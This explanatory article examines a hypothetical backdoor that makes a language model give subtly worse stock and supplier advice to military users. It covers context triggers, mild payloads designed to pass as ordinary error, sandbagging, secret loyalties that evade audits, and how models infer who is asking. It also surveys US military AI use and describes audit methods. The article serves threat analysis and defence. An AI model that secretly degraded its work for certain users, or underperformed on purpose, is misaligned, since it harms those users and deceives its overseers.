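# Language models trained to give military users subtly worse logistics and procurement advice

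## What is sabotage that waits for a military user?

Sabotage that waits for a military user is a hypothetical attack in which someone trains a language model to help most people well, but to give slightly worse advice about supplies or purchases when the conversation suggests that the user makes decisions for an armed force. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case. To study the threat, researchers have built models with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and a few security analysts have written about military versions of it.

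In a fictional example, a supply office at a military airfield looks after a fleet of transport helicopters. It asks a model how low its stock of spare hydraulic pumps should get before it orders more, and which of two bids to supply the pumps it should accept.

Suppose the fleet wears out four pumps a month on average and an order takes three months to arrive. The office can expect to use twelve pumps while it waits, but it needs a margin because failures are not evenly spaced. If pumps fail independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson distribution), an office that reorders when 18 remain will run short during about 4% of waits, compared with about 16% if it reorders at 15. The choice between bids is also close, because one firm asks 6% less but delivered late on two of its last five contracts, while its rival has always delivered on time.

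When a civilian helicopter operator with the same pumps, records and two bids asks the model, it recommends 18 pumps and the punctual firm. It recommends 15 pumps and the cheaper firm to the military supply office, with a sensible paragraph about storage costs and value for money. An experienced officer could defend either part of the advice the supply office received.

### How hidden behaviour gets into a model

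Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of this training. The model is a large network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are called weights. When the output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights. During pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. During fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, they continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or they reward outputs they like and penalise outputs they don't. Different companies sometimes handle different stages. For example, a contractor might take an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and fine-tune it on maintenance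 manuals.

Anyone who can influence the training examples can therefore influence the model's behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to attacks of this kind, calls an attack data poisoning when an adversary controls part of the training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper on tampering with AI systems, explains why this may be harder to deal with than tampering with ordinary software. Security tools can flag an altered line of code, but a poisoned example becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system.

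A backdoor is a behaviour that a model has been trained to show only under a particular condition. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima. But if a certain short phrase comes before the same question, the model agrees that the capital is Quito. The phrase is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor. The payload is the behaviour it activates, in this case agreeing with the user's mistake.

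Khilar describes a backdoored model with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered questions that produce the payload, and in a working backdoor it is close to 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the model gets right. A stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 88% for the models in Khilar's work, so an owner who checks only ordinary questions sees no difference.

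### Three conditions

Sabotage that waits for a military user is a backdoor that someone deliberately put in a language model. It has an unusual trigger, a military context, and an unusually mild payload, since the harm in any single answer is small enough to pass for ordinary error.

Khilar's phrase is a fixed string of words, but other backdoors respond to meaning. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these two kinds syntactic and semantic triggers. A context trigger is semantic and consists of meaning or circumstance, such as the user's apparent role. One model that researchers built for *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) has a context trigger that activates when the user mentions working for the Department of Justice and requests a policy position. The supply office fits the same pattern, with a military asker and a supply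 question. In speech models, the trigger can be as narrow as one person's natural voice, as Krčo, Dodd and colleagues showed in *You Are the Trigger* (2026).

With a context trigger, the user doesn't have to type anything unusual, and an auditor has no specific phrase to search for. But a context trigger is also less precise than a fixed phrase. A retired mechanic or a novelist writing about a quartermaster may sound military enough to activate the backdoor. Each false activation, in which the payload appears for someone other than the intended target, gives an outsider a chance to notice it.

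The harm has to be small because of who the target is. Vassilev and colleagues note that a trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment, because otherwise it would affect the system's normal usefulness and make users suspicious. A military context is rare among the general public, but it is present in every conversation in the supply office, so the staff would see the payload all year and would never see the better answers for comparison. They would probably notice a crude payload, such as advice to stock three pumps, within a week. The payload therefore has to be mild enough to escape notice, since it can't rely on a rare trigger to hide it as a backdoor with a fixed phrase can.

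How mild the sabotage must be to pass for ordinary error depends on how often models err without it. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions on military rules such as when troops may engage and how they must treat detainees, gives a rough idea. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to 95.4% for GPT-4o, so the models got between about 5% and 19% of answers wrong. These are mostly older models, and the questions are not about stock levels. But supply questions often have no single right answer, so if anything there is more room for slightly bad advice.

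*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Evan Miyazono's 2025 proposal for a US government testing programme, was an early public statement of this worry. It imagines a model that becomes extremely dovish, or simply unreliable, when a particular city is mentioned. In a military system, one mention could bias the model's answers to every later question, whether it was helping to interpret a battlefield or supporting supply chain decisions. The scenario anticipates the target well but the mechanism only partly, because a city's name is close to a fixed phrase, and a journalist or a travel agent could set it off as easily as a staff officer. Miyazono did not say how large the errors would be. He also uses "sleeper agent" to cover triggers that arise by accident, which are excluded here because the definition requires deliberate intent.

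### Faults that look similar

Most bad advice has an innocent cause, which can be hard to identify. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, reported that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and early September. Users had complained early on, but the company found it difficult to distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in feedback. After a second episode in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced worse responses for some users to three separate changes affecting the company's coding tool and two related products. The interface that outside software uses to reach the models directly was unaffected.

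In that second episode, two customers of the same developer could have received answers of different quality in the same month, depending on which product they used, without anyone intending it. (Anthropic says it never degrades its models on purpose.) So even if the supply office could show that it gets worse advice than the civilian operator, to establish sabotage it would still have to show that the military context caused the difference and that someone intended this.

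Military users already encounter refusals from language models, and an officer who gets one knows it and can ask someone else. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Rates of outright refusal reached 98.2%, and rates of softer deflection ranged from 0% to 21.3%. In ARMOR 2025, the model that refused most often turned down only nine questions, or 1.7%. Much of the gap probably comes from the different questions, since the veterans wrote theirs specifically to measure refusals. Deflection is harder to interpret than refusal, because a vague answer could come from caution or from something worse. The payload in the supply office, by contrast, is a complete, confident answer that is three pumps short.

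The payload is sandbagging in the broad sense of deliberately performing below one's real ability. Researchers mostly use the word more narrowly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines it as deliberately suppressing ability during evaluations. The worry in that case is that developers will trust a dangerous model because it looks weak in tests. The supply office has the opposite problem, because the model performs at its best in tests and worse when the office uses it.

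The closest experimental work is in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models deliberately given a hidden behaviour (papers call them "model organisms"). These models performed badly unless a condition held, such as the presence of a password. Sabotage that waits for a military user has the same structure with the condition reversed, so the model performs well unless the user seems to be military. The researchers also required a sandbagging model to do significantly better with the password than without it, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it was holding back an ability or had never had it. In the fictional example, the model's answer of 18 to the civilian operator shows that it can do the sum. A matched-pair test gathers such evidence deliberately by giving the model the same problem twice and changing only who appears to be asking.

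### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into two classes. Model sabotage degrades the whole model, making it less intelligent, less able to act on its own or more wasteful of computing power. Model subversion embeds specific malicious behaviour in the model so that it advances the attacker's interests. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because a general loss of ability shows up in performance monitoring and benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

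Sabotage that waits for a military user counts as subversion in this scheme, because the model gives worse advice only under that condition and will look healthy on a benchmark that never includes a military user. It is sabotage only in the everyday sense that the supply office gets worse advice.

Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. They think evaluators can uncover this by prompting a model repeatedly on politically sensitive subjects, since the slant is always there. That test would miss the problem with the pump count, which isn't a political subject and would come out as 18 every time a civilian tester asked. The second form is the basic backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne define it by trigger phrases, but one of their own examples uses a context trigger, in which a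 model infers from clues that it is working on US government software and introduces subtle vulnerabilities. The supply office's problem is almost the same, with a stock level in place of the software. The most severe form is the sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. At the time of writing, they judged that models lacked the ability to do this but might gain it in the near future.

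*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses "secret loyalty" more widely, for a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, when operators, auditors and users do not know of the loyalty. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The paper places such loyalties on two dimensions, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* briefly describes the ends of each. Breadth of activation runs from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model continuously assessing its circumstances. Breadth of action runs from one pre-specified act to whatever the model chooses for itself.

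A loyalty can therefore be quite narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built test models that favour a principal only under specific conditions. Black-box audits, which examine only inputs and outputs, mostly failed to find the loyalty. Dave Banerjee's later essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical model that is helpful on 99% of queries but nudges its answers towards North Korea's framing when the conversation touches on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. The topic alone activates that model's loyalty. In the supply office, the topic is ordinary, and the user's identity activates the loyalty instead.

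Sabotage that waits for a military user activates somewhat more broadly than sabotage triggered by a password. The attacker chooses the condition in advance in both cases, but here the model has to infer from scattered signs that the user is military, and this condition may hold in thousands of conversations a day.

Breadth of action is harder to settle, because two quite different models would give the same answer of 15 pumps. The first has been trained to set stock levels a little low for military users, by an amount that varies from question to question. Joe Kwon's essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* would class this as a backdoor, even though its trigger is semantic, because the attacker has specified the behaviour and the model carries out a learned association. The second has been given only a goal, such as weakening this air force, and works out for itself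 which shortages would hurt and which errors a reviewer would miss. It would sit near the broad end and would need much more ability. The first is the better default assumption because the slight, steady harm in the definition requires nothing more complex.

The case counts as a secret loyalty only if there is a principal whose interests the model serves, and the answers to the office's two questions differ in how much they show about who that might be. A low stock figure harms someone, but nothing in the answer shows who gains, whereas a recommendation between bids includes the name of the firm that would benefit. If the attacker wants to steer contracts to one firm, or to firms from one country, an auditor can check whether the model recommends those firms more often to military buyers than to civilian ones.

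## Which supply decisions do armed forces already put to language models?

A supply office in the US military can already ask a commercial language model how many pumps to keep in stock. The Pentagon has made such models available to its whole workforce, and its logistics organisations are building their own AI tools, although much of the software that handles orders isn't a language model. More public information is available about the United States than about any other country.

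### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the US defence department's platform for commercial language models. It opened on 9 December 2025 and serves a workforce of about 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). Users can chat with a model, upload files, and get answers based on those files or the web (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations*, 2026). An officer could therefore upload two bids and ask which is better.

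About 80,000 people in the War Department (the defence department, which the Trump administration renamed by executive order) used generative AI before GenAI.mil launched. The platform passed a million users within two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It had almost 1.7 million by early July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

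The latest figures for GenAI.mil's users conflict. On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, put the total at 1.7 million (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). Two days later, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) attributed that higher figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. The platform can't have had more users in one week than in total, so Mazol may have been repeating July's number, or the two officials may have been counting different things.

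Many of these people use the platform lightly. In May, CDO Magazine reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts, an average of about 44 per user over more than five months. But Mazol also said that roughly half a million people now seem to use generative AI almost every day in their jobs.

The platform began with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). A dispute over limits on military use has kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data. The clearance concerns how safely the hosting environment stores and processes information, not whether the models give good advice. Mazol said the department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks.

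Staff can also build agents, which on this platform are versions of a model customised for a particular task. They built 100,000 in about two weeks in April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, and the Department of War counted hundreds of thousands within six months of the launch. These totals aren't broken down by purpose, so they are weak evidence about supply work.

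Officials mostly give examples of drafting. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, mentioned job descriptions and a report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of 200. The department expects its version of ChatGPT to support document-heavy work in several fields, including logistics, but a logistics document could be anything from a packing list to a plan for stocking an airfield.

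There is even less evidence from contracting offices. A photograph published with Michael's remarks shows a staff sergeant and contracting officer at Fort Hood, Texas, who, according to the caption, uses generative AI to streamline contract support. She might use it to format a solicitation, summarise a bid or compare two bids, and only comparing bids would resemble the choice between pump suppliers.

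The main check on an ordinary chat is the person who asked the question. Michael said that the platform has guardrails and written policies, but he compared them to the rules for using a web browser, which restrict what staff may do with the tool and can't establish whether an answer is right. He also said that 50,000 people had signed up for training, equal to about 3% of the platform's 1.5 million users at the time, and that there was a waiting list.

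### The Defense Logistics Agency and deterministic tools

The Defense Logistics Agency, which manages the US armed forces' global supply chain, has been warier of chatbots. Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said in November 2025 that the agency had justified its AI spending by concentrating on "deterministic models", whose results people can trust more (Nextgov, *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says*, 2025). At another event, he said the agency had explored tools such as ChatGPT and decided that logistics needed something more accurate and deterministic (GovCIO Media, *AI's Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics*). A project at the Army War College concluded that large language models are "fundamentally misaligned with military needs", according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal.

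Conventional stock software is usually deterministic, meaning it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. It applies a formula to numbers such as four pump failures a month and a three-month wait for replacements, and returns a reorder point of, say, 18 pumps. It has no conversation from which to infer who is asking, so an air force and a civilian operator who enter the same numbers get the same answer. Someone could still tamper with the software, but an auditor could check the result by redoing the calculation by hand.

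Roberts was talking about accuracy and confidence rather than sabotage. Determinism alone would be little protection against sabotage, because a backdoored language model that recommends 15 pumps to every military user is also consistent. The protection comes from a calculation that someone can inspect and repeat.

Nextgov reported that the agency had more than 55 models in production, testing or use, in areas such as demand planning and supply chain risk. Given Roberts's stated preference, most are probably conventional forecasting models. The agency also handled about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, and Roberts said the next step was to process difficult orders without sending them to a person to fix. He did not say that the agency would use a language model for this. A language model that took over those orders would be carrying out purchases rather than advising on them, and would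 remove a human check.

The agency's automation is hard to interpret because the word "bot" covers two kinds of software. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes bots that follow fixed rules. Employees with some software training build them to route referrals, notify suppliers, retrieve proof of delivery and tidy records after a contract award. They test each bot under a range of conditions before it goes into service, and keep the test plans for audit. In one award period the bots completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours of work. None of these tasks requires a language model, and the tests suit software whose correct output is known in advance.

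By September 2026 the agency also had nearly 200 bots based on agentic AI running autonomously, according to Konkel's *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (2026). "Agentic" usually describes a language model that can plan steps and use other software, so the agency may have become less cautious since the previous November. But the number of bots is poor evidence of exposure, because a bot that resets passwords counts the same as one that chooses suppliers. According to GovCIO Media, the agency's earlier AI agents worked in customer service and IT.

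The "digital employee" is still largely a plan. Roberts described it in the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026) as an assistant that would gather scattered data so that analysts and procurement staff could concentrate on their work. The agency's existing virtual assistant is simpler and helps customers track their orders. Customers would notice a wrong delivery date when the order didn't arrive.

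Officials at the agency consistently say that people will keep the decisions. In February 2026, Roberts said that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy and should be a decision enabler, not a decision maker (Mahoney, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*, 2026). The agency opened a transformation centre in July to speed up its use of AI. *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026) describes plans for agents that run in the background and flag matters for staff. Staff would still decide what to do about each flagged item, but the agents would affect which items they see, and a shortage that an agent doesn't flag may not get a decision.

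### Planning tools in the commands

When the war with Iran began in February 2026, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, moved data scientists onto the floor of its operations centre, where they made about 33 applications in two weeks. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, described the applications to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. He asked for a working version of each within 24 hours. The team then improved them with feedback from users, and some are still in use.

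One application read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command, such as those about permission to fly over a country. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise a day's aircraft and cargo records for the commander, General Randall Reed. That summary, which included how many movements were late, used to take four or five people hours to prepare.

Samuelson did not name the model behind these tools, but summarising cables and answering questions about them is typical work for a language model. The team built the tools in Maven Smart System, Palantir's data platform. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command has used Claude through Maven. Both tools retrieve and summarise information rather than recommend actions. The underlying records remain in Maven, so an officer who doubts the number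 of late flights can count them. An omitted cable is harder to catch, because a reader who sees only the summary has no reason to look for it.

Reed himself warned in a conference speech that adversaries may tamper with algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (DefenseScoop, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, 2026). He was describing dramatic failures rather than slightly low stock levels. In the same speech he proposed using AI to randomise routes and forecast demand, and forecasting demand is similar to the pump question.

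The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool would go further than Transportation Command's summaries. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded two prototype contracts in January 2026, and logisticians at several organisations, including the Defense Logistics Agency and US Northern Command, will give feedback until at least March 2027. Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026) describes software that combines logistics data, flags shortfalls and recommends courses of action, such as sending supplies by air, road, rail or sea. Planners and senior leaders then decide. It is unclear whether a language model or conventional software generates the recommendations.

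Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of Northern Command told the network that the tool takes seconds to produce an analysis that would take a group with a spreadsheet days or weeks, and that it should be easy for leaders who aren't logisticians to use. Both features make its recommendations harder to check, because redoing the work by hand would lose most of the time saved, and some of those leaders couldn't do it anyway. Toomey also said that the tool weighs a plan's pros and cons objectively, without the attachment people develop to plans they have worked on, which may be true if it hasn't been trained to give worse advice.

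The Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" for supplying forces across the Pacific, as Hlad reported in *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). The name suggests that it recommends rather than drafts, but doesn't show whether it contains a language model, because developers also call rule-based and optimisation software "decision engines".

The general policy is for people to decide with AI's help. Robert Mantz, who oversees the Pentagon's research on supplying forces under attack, said at an event that the aim was to give a commander data for deciding whether the next operation has enough support (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges*, 2026). A commander's ability to catch bad advice depends on what other information the commander has. In spring 2026 a false intelligence report, made with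 the help of AI, claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. It circulated across the US military and set off planning for a response before anyone caught the error, according to sources who spoke to Lillis and Cohen for *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The case involved intelligence rather than supply, and nobody has suggested sabotage. But the claim spread even though it was alarming enough to invite scrutiny, and a routine supply figure, such as a reorder point of 15, would invite much less scrutiny.

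### Which decisions could bad advice reach?

*The Army Doesn't Need Better Logistics AI*, an essay from the University of Arkansas's Walton College of Business, argues that the Army's problem is less forecasting than deciding who may trigger replenishment and on what signals. The same question helps to sort these uses, because a decision is exposed to subtly bad advice if a language model's judgement is one of the signals and nobody works out the answer independently.

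By that standard, a rule-based bot that notifies suppliers is not exposed, and neither is a stock program that calculates a reorder point from recorded demand. Drafting is mostly safe too. If the supply office has already chosen the punctual firm and asks a model to write the award letter, an officer can easily check that the letter names the right company. Summaries are partly exposed because a model can leave out important information. The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool and the Marines' engine would be exposed if they rely on language models for their recommendations. The agency's autonomous bots would also be exposed if any of them choose quantities or suppliers.

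Ordinary chat is the clearest way for armed forces to be exposed to such advice, and also the least documented. An officer with access to GenAI.mil can ask for a stock level or a view on two bids, and the exchange need not pass through any logistics system. The advice can also end up in software that is otherwise safe. If the model recommends reordering when stock falls to 15 and the officer enters that number into a conventional stock program, the program will reorder at 15 every time. It will still pass its tests, because it is correctly applying the setting the officer entered.

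## How could a model tell that it is advising a military decision-maker?

A language model cannot independently check who is using it. It can only infer this from its context, the text it receives before it answers. The context includes the user's messages and may include instructions from the organisation running the service, details of the user's account, uploaded files and the output of other software. Some of this text, such as a job title, is evidence of who is asking, and some, such as a stock list, is evidence of the task. The two usually match, but an officer can ask about a family car, and a civilian company can set stock levels for an air force.

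A backdoor only needs a pattern that is common in military supply offices and uncommon elsewhere, so it can work without identifying every military user correctly. Research on what models infer about users has mostly covered age, gender, education, occupation and employer rather than military service, so applying it to military supply offices involves some guesswork.

### Who is asking

A user's stated role is the plainest evidence of identity, but it isn't very reliable. A wargamer can claim to be a general, and an officer who uses the same tool every day has little reason to mention their rank. An auditor can easily vary the stated role by changing one sentence and leaving the rest of the question alone.

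The organisation running a service places instructions before each conversation. These operator instructions are better evidence because users normally can't change them, but they describe the service rather than the person using it. If GenAI.mil's instructions name the department, the same name appears whether the user is a contracting officer choosing a supplier or a colleague drafting a job description. An auditor who wants to vary the instructions needs control of the deployment or a copy of it.

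Account details can identify a person or an employer without the user typing anything. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, puts a logged-in user's email address into the model's context. They gave two Claude models the same tasks under 280 identities, changing details such as the email address and a file of remembered facts about the user. The identities included 70 well-known people in AI and 70 invented people with the same employers. With the well-known people, the model's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than with members of the general public. Confidence also fell with the invented colleagues, but by less, so the employer alone seems to have had some effect.

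These shifts are small and appeared in tasks that called for judgement or self-assessment. Several pilot tasks showed no effect, and those tended to be objective questions that the model already answered almost perfectly. The pump calculation is closer to the objective questions, so ordinary sensitivity to an employer's name probably wouldn't change the answer from 18 to 15. Still, some models' contexts already contain the kind of evidence a trigger would need, and it affects some of their answers. An auditor can copy the design by changing the account details and keeping the task fixed.

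Writing style is the hardest evidence of identity to remove, because it is present in everything a person types. It is also ambiguous, since veterans, contractors and novelists can all write like serving officers. An auditor can ask the same question in several styles, but rewording may drop a detail or shift the emphasis, and the answer might then change for reasons unrelated to who appears to be asking.

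An auditor cannot assume that a model will respond the same way to different signs of a user's identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's social group, including names and explicit statements, across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues gave highly correlated results overall, but the responses varied enough to change conclusions about bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that models responded more similarly to different groups signaled by the same cue than to the same group signaled by different cues.

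Both papers concern social groups, but the problem also applies to supply advice. If a model recommends 18 pumps to someone who claims to be an air force officer, the auditor has ruled out little more than a response to that claim. A better test conveys the military identity in several ways, and does the same for the civilian identity used for comparison.

### What the user is doing

The subject of a question is weak evidence of military use, since a civilian operator may fly the same helicopters and buy the same pumps. Documents such as military requisition forms are stronger evidence because they are unlikely to turn up in a civilian office by chance, although suppliers and contractors also handle them. Connected tools may be stronger still. A model that can place orders in an air force's stock system is probably affecting real stock, but the system could be a copy used to train new staff.

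A series of tasks can reveal how a model is being used even when no single message does. Almost anyone might ask one question about pumps, but fewer people would spend a week asking about the same airfield.

Evidence about the user can also change partway through a conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tracked how Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, internally represented the user's age. The representation changed at once when the user announced that someone else had taken over, and within one or two turns when the switch was abrupt. This finding about age in a small model may not hold for military status in a large one, but it gives auditors a reason to change the apparent user mid-session and record whether and how soon the advice changes.

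It is harder for an auditor to vary the use fairly than to vary the user's identity, because a different use may have a different right answer. A military fleet may fly in dustier places, or its owner may tolerate less risk of running short, so 18 pumps could be too few. The auditor therefore has to state everything that affects the calculation, including the failure rate, the wait for a pump and the acceptable risk of a shortage. With those fixed, the answer is 18 whoever owns the helicopters. The auditor can then put the same figures into a civilian form and a military one, or connect the model to two dummy databases that differ only in the owner's name. Varying a whole sequence of tasks takes more work, since every step needs a civilian counterpart.

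An auditor who doesn't know which details matter can search for them automatically. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that rewrite a short passage of context to change a model's output. In one task, a story about a hiker could end with "triumphant" or "injured". The search replaced a sentence about checking the forecast and packing extra water with one about choosing unsuitable gear, which made "injured" more likely. In another task, the model had to call a politician's healthcare plan "rash" or "sound", and the search produced a nonsensical sentence about fever and headaches that exploited the medical meaning of "rash".

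Graham and colleagues found that existing methods struggle to produce text that is both effective and fluent. A search of this kind also needs a measurable target. For the supply office, the auditor could search for context that lowers the recommended stock, but would have to keep the search from changing the figures, because a fleet with fewer failures does need fewer pumps.

### What models can infer from text

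By 2023, language models could infer a good deal about a writer from ordinary text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on comments from 520 Reddit users, asking them to infer eight personal attributes, such as age, location and occupation. GPT-4, the most accurate of the nine, was right 85.5% of the time overall and 71.6% for occupation. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer is in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre.

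GPT-4's answer counted as right if it agreed with human labellers, who had also worked from the comments and could see which forum each one came from. The people who wrote the comments never confirmed the answers. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and an officer's terse question about pumps would often reveal less. But the models tested are three years old, and current ones are much more capable.

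Removing the obvious details helped only partly. After a commercial tool removed places, organisations, dates and similar information, GPT-4 still identified the writer's location about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Across the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest cases but by only 8 points on the hardest, where the evidence was more indirect. A supply office that deleted its unit's name from every question would probably get a similar result, because much of the less obvious evidence would remain.

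A model can also ask users for information it lacks. Staab and colleagues ran 224 simulated conversations in which GPT-4 chatted pleasantly while following a hidden instruction to find out the user's age, sex and place of residence. Its guesses were right 59.2% of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal the answers. Questions from a model that gives supply advice would arouse less suspicion, because a good adviser ought to ask what a user's helicopters are for.

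A model can also use evidence that the user didn't write. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), models inferred people's employment and education from the adverts they saw online, and did so better than human annotators. Income was difficult for both. Accuracy figures can mislead, however. A rule that guessed "employed full-time" for everyone was right 56.7% of the time. Similarly, a rule that called every user of a public chatbot a civilian would nearly always be right, but it would be useless as a trigger because it would never identify a military user.

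### How a model represents its user

A model's inferences about its user may be detectable in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers look for them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict a fact, such as the user's age group, from the activations. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B that identified users' age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 94% to 98%. They presented this as evidence that the model builds an internal model of its user.

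Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, challenged that conclusion. The conversations came from language models playing users with each attribute, so the wording itself might have revealed the attribute. Garg trained a classifier on the frequencies of words and short letter sequences, without using a pretrained language model. It scored 98% for age, the same as the probe, and 92% for gender, against the probe's 94%. For education it did slightly better than the probe. The original accuracies therefore can't establish that the model inferred anything beyond what was plain from the wording. Garg adds that the model might still have done so, and that a proper test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

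A backdoor could be triggered by military vocabulary alone or by the model's broader representation of its user. The first kind would activate in a military supply office even if the model had no such representation. An auditor could distinguish the two by testing prompts whose wording conflicts with the other evidence about the user, such as a question without military vocabulary sent from an account at an air base.

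*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of an internal representation of the user, because the researchers could edit it and change how a model behaved. They gave three small open-weight models about 58,000 conversations and prompts, and had each model answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They then trained two simple mappings for each model. One compressed the model's activations after a conversation into 128 numbers, and the other inserted those numbers into a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. The researchers adjusted the mappings until the second copy's answers about the user were similar to the first's, which was possible only if the 128 numbers carried the information.

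In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the representation of a user attribute towards a chosen value, such as from male to female, changed 78% of the answers about that attribute, compared with 13% for a random edit of the same size. The edits were not very precise, and also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. When the researchers shifted the user's inferred intent from adversarial to benign, the model's refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. A context trigger needs something like this, where an unstated inference about the user changes the response to an identical request.

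Holmov and colleagues studied 13 attributes, but neither occupation nor military service was among them. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar cues but only 0.43 on natural conversations. A model may therefore represent a user who says "I am a supply officer" differently from one whose messages only suggest it. An audit that relies on explicit statements like this could miss a trigger that responds to indirect cues.

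Omitting the user's identity does not make a comparison neutral. Holmov and colleagues averaged the models' representations of users over many conversations and found a default user who was male, European, middle-income and well-intentioned, although the models were confident only about the good intentions.

### Distinctions that nobody wrote down

An attacker might want a model to give worse advice to anyone who decides on supplies for a particular air force. But the model can learn to rely on any feature that separates the military training examples from the others, whether or not it identifies those people. If all the military examples happened to mention bad weather, the model might learn to give worse advice whenever a prompt mentions bad weather.

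Garg trained a word-counting classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5. It identified the user's gender with 95% accuracy in other GPT-3.5 conversations, but with 76% accuracy in conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. The classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a man or a woman.

Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a method that turns activations into readable descriptions. The descriptions suggested that the model had concluded, from very little evidence, that the user was a native speaker of the other language. One message that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when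 the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found it. Some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. Nobody had told the model to guess users' native languages, but guessing would have helped it predict those mismatched responses. Finding these examples was important confirmation, because the readable descriptions sometimes include invented details.

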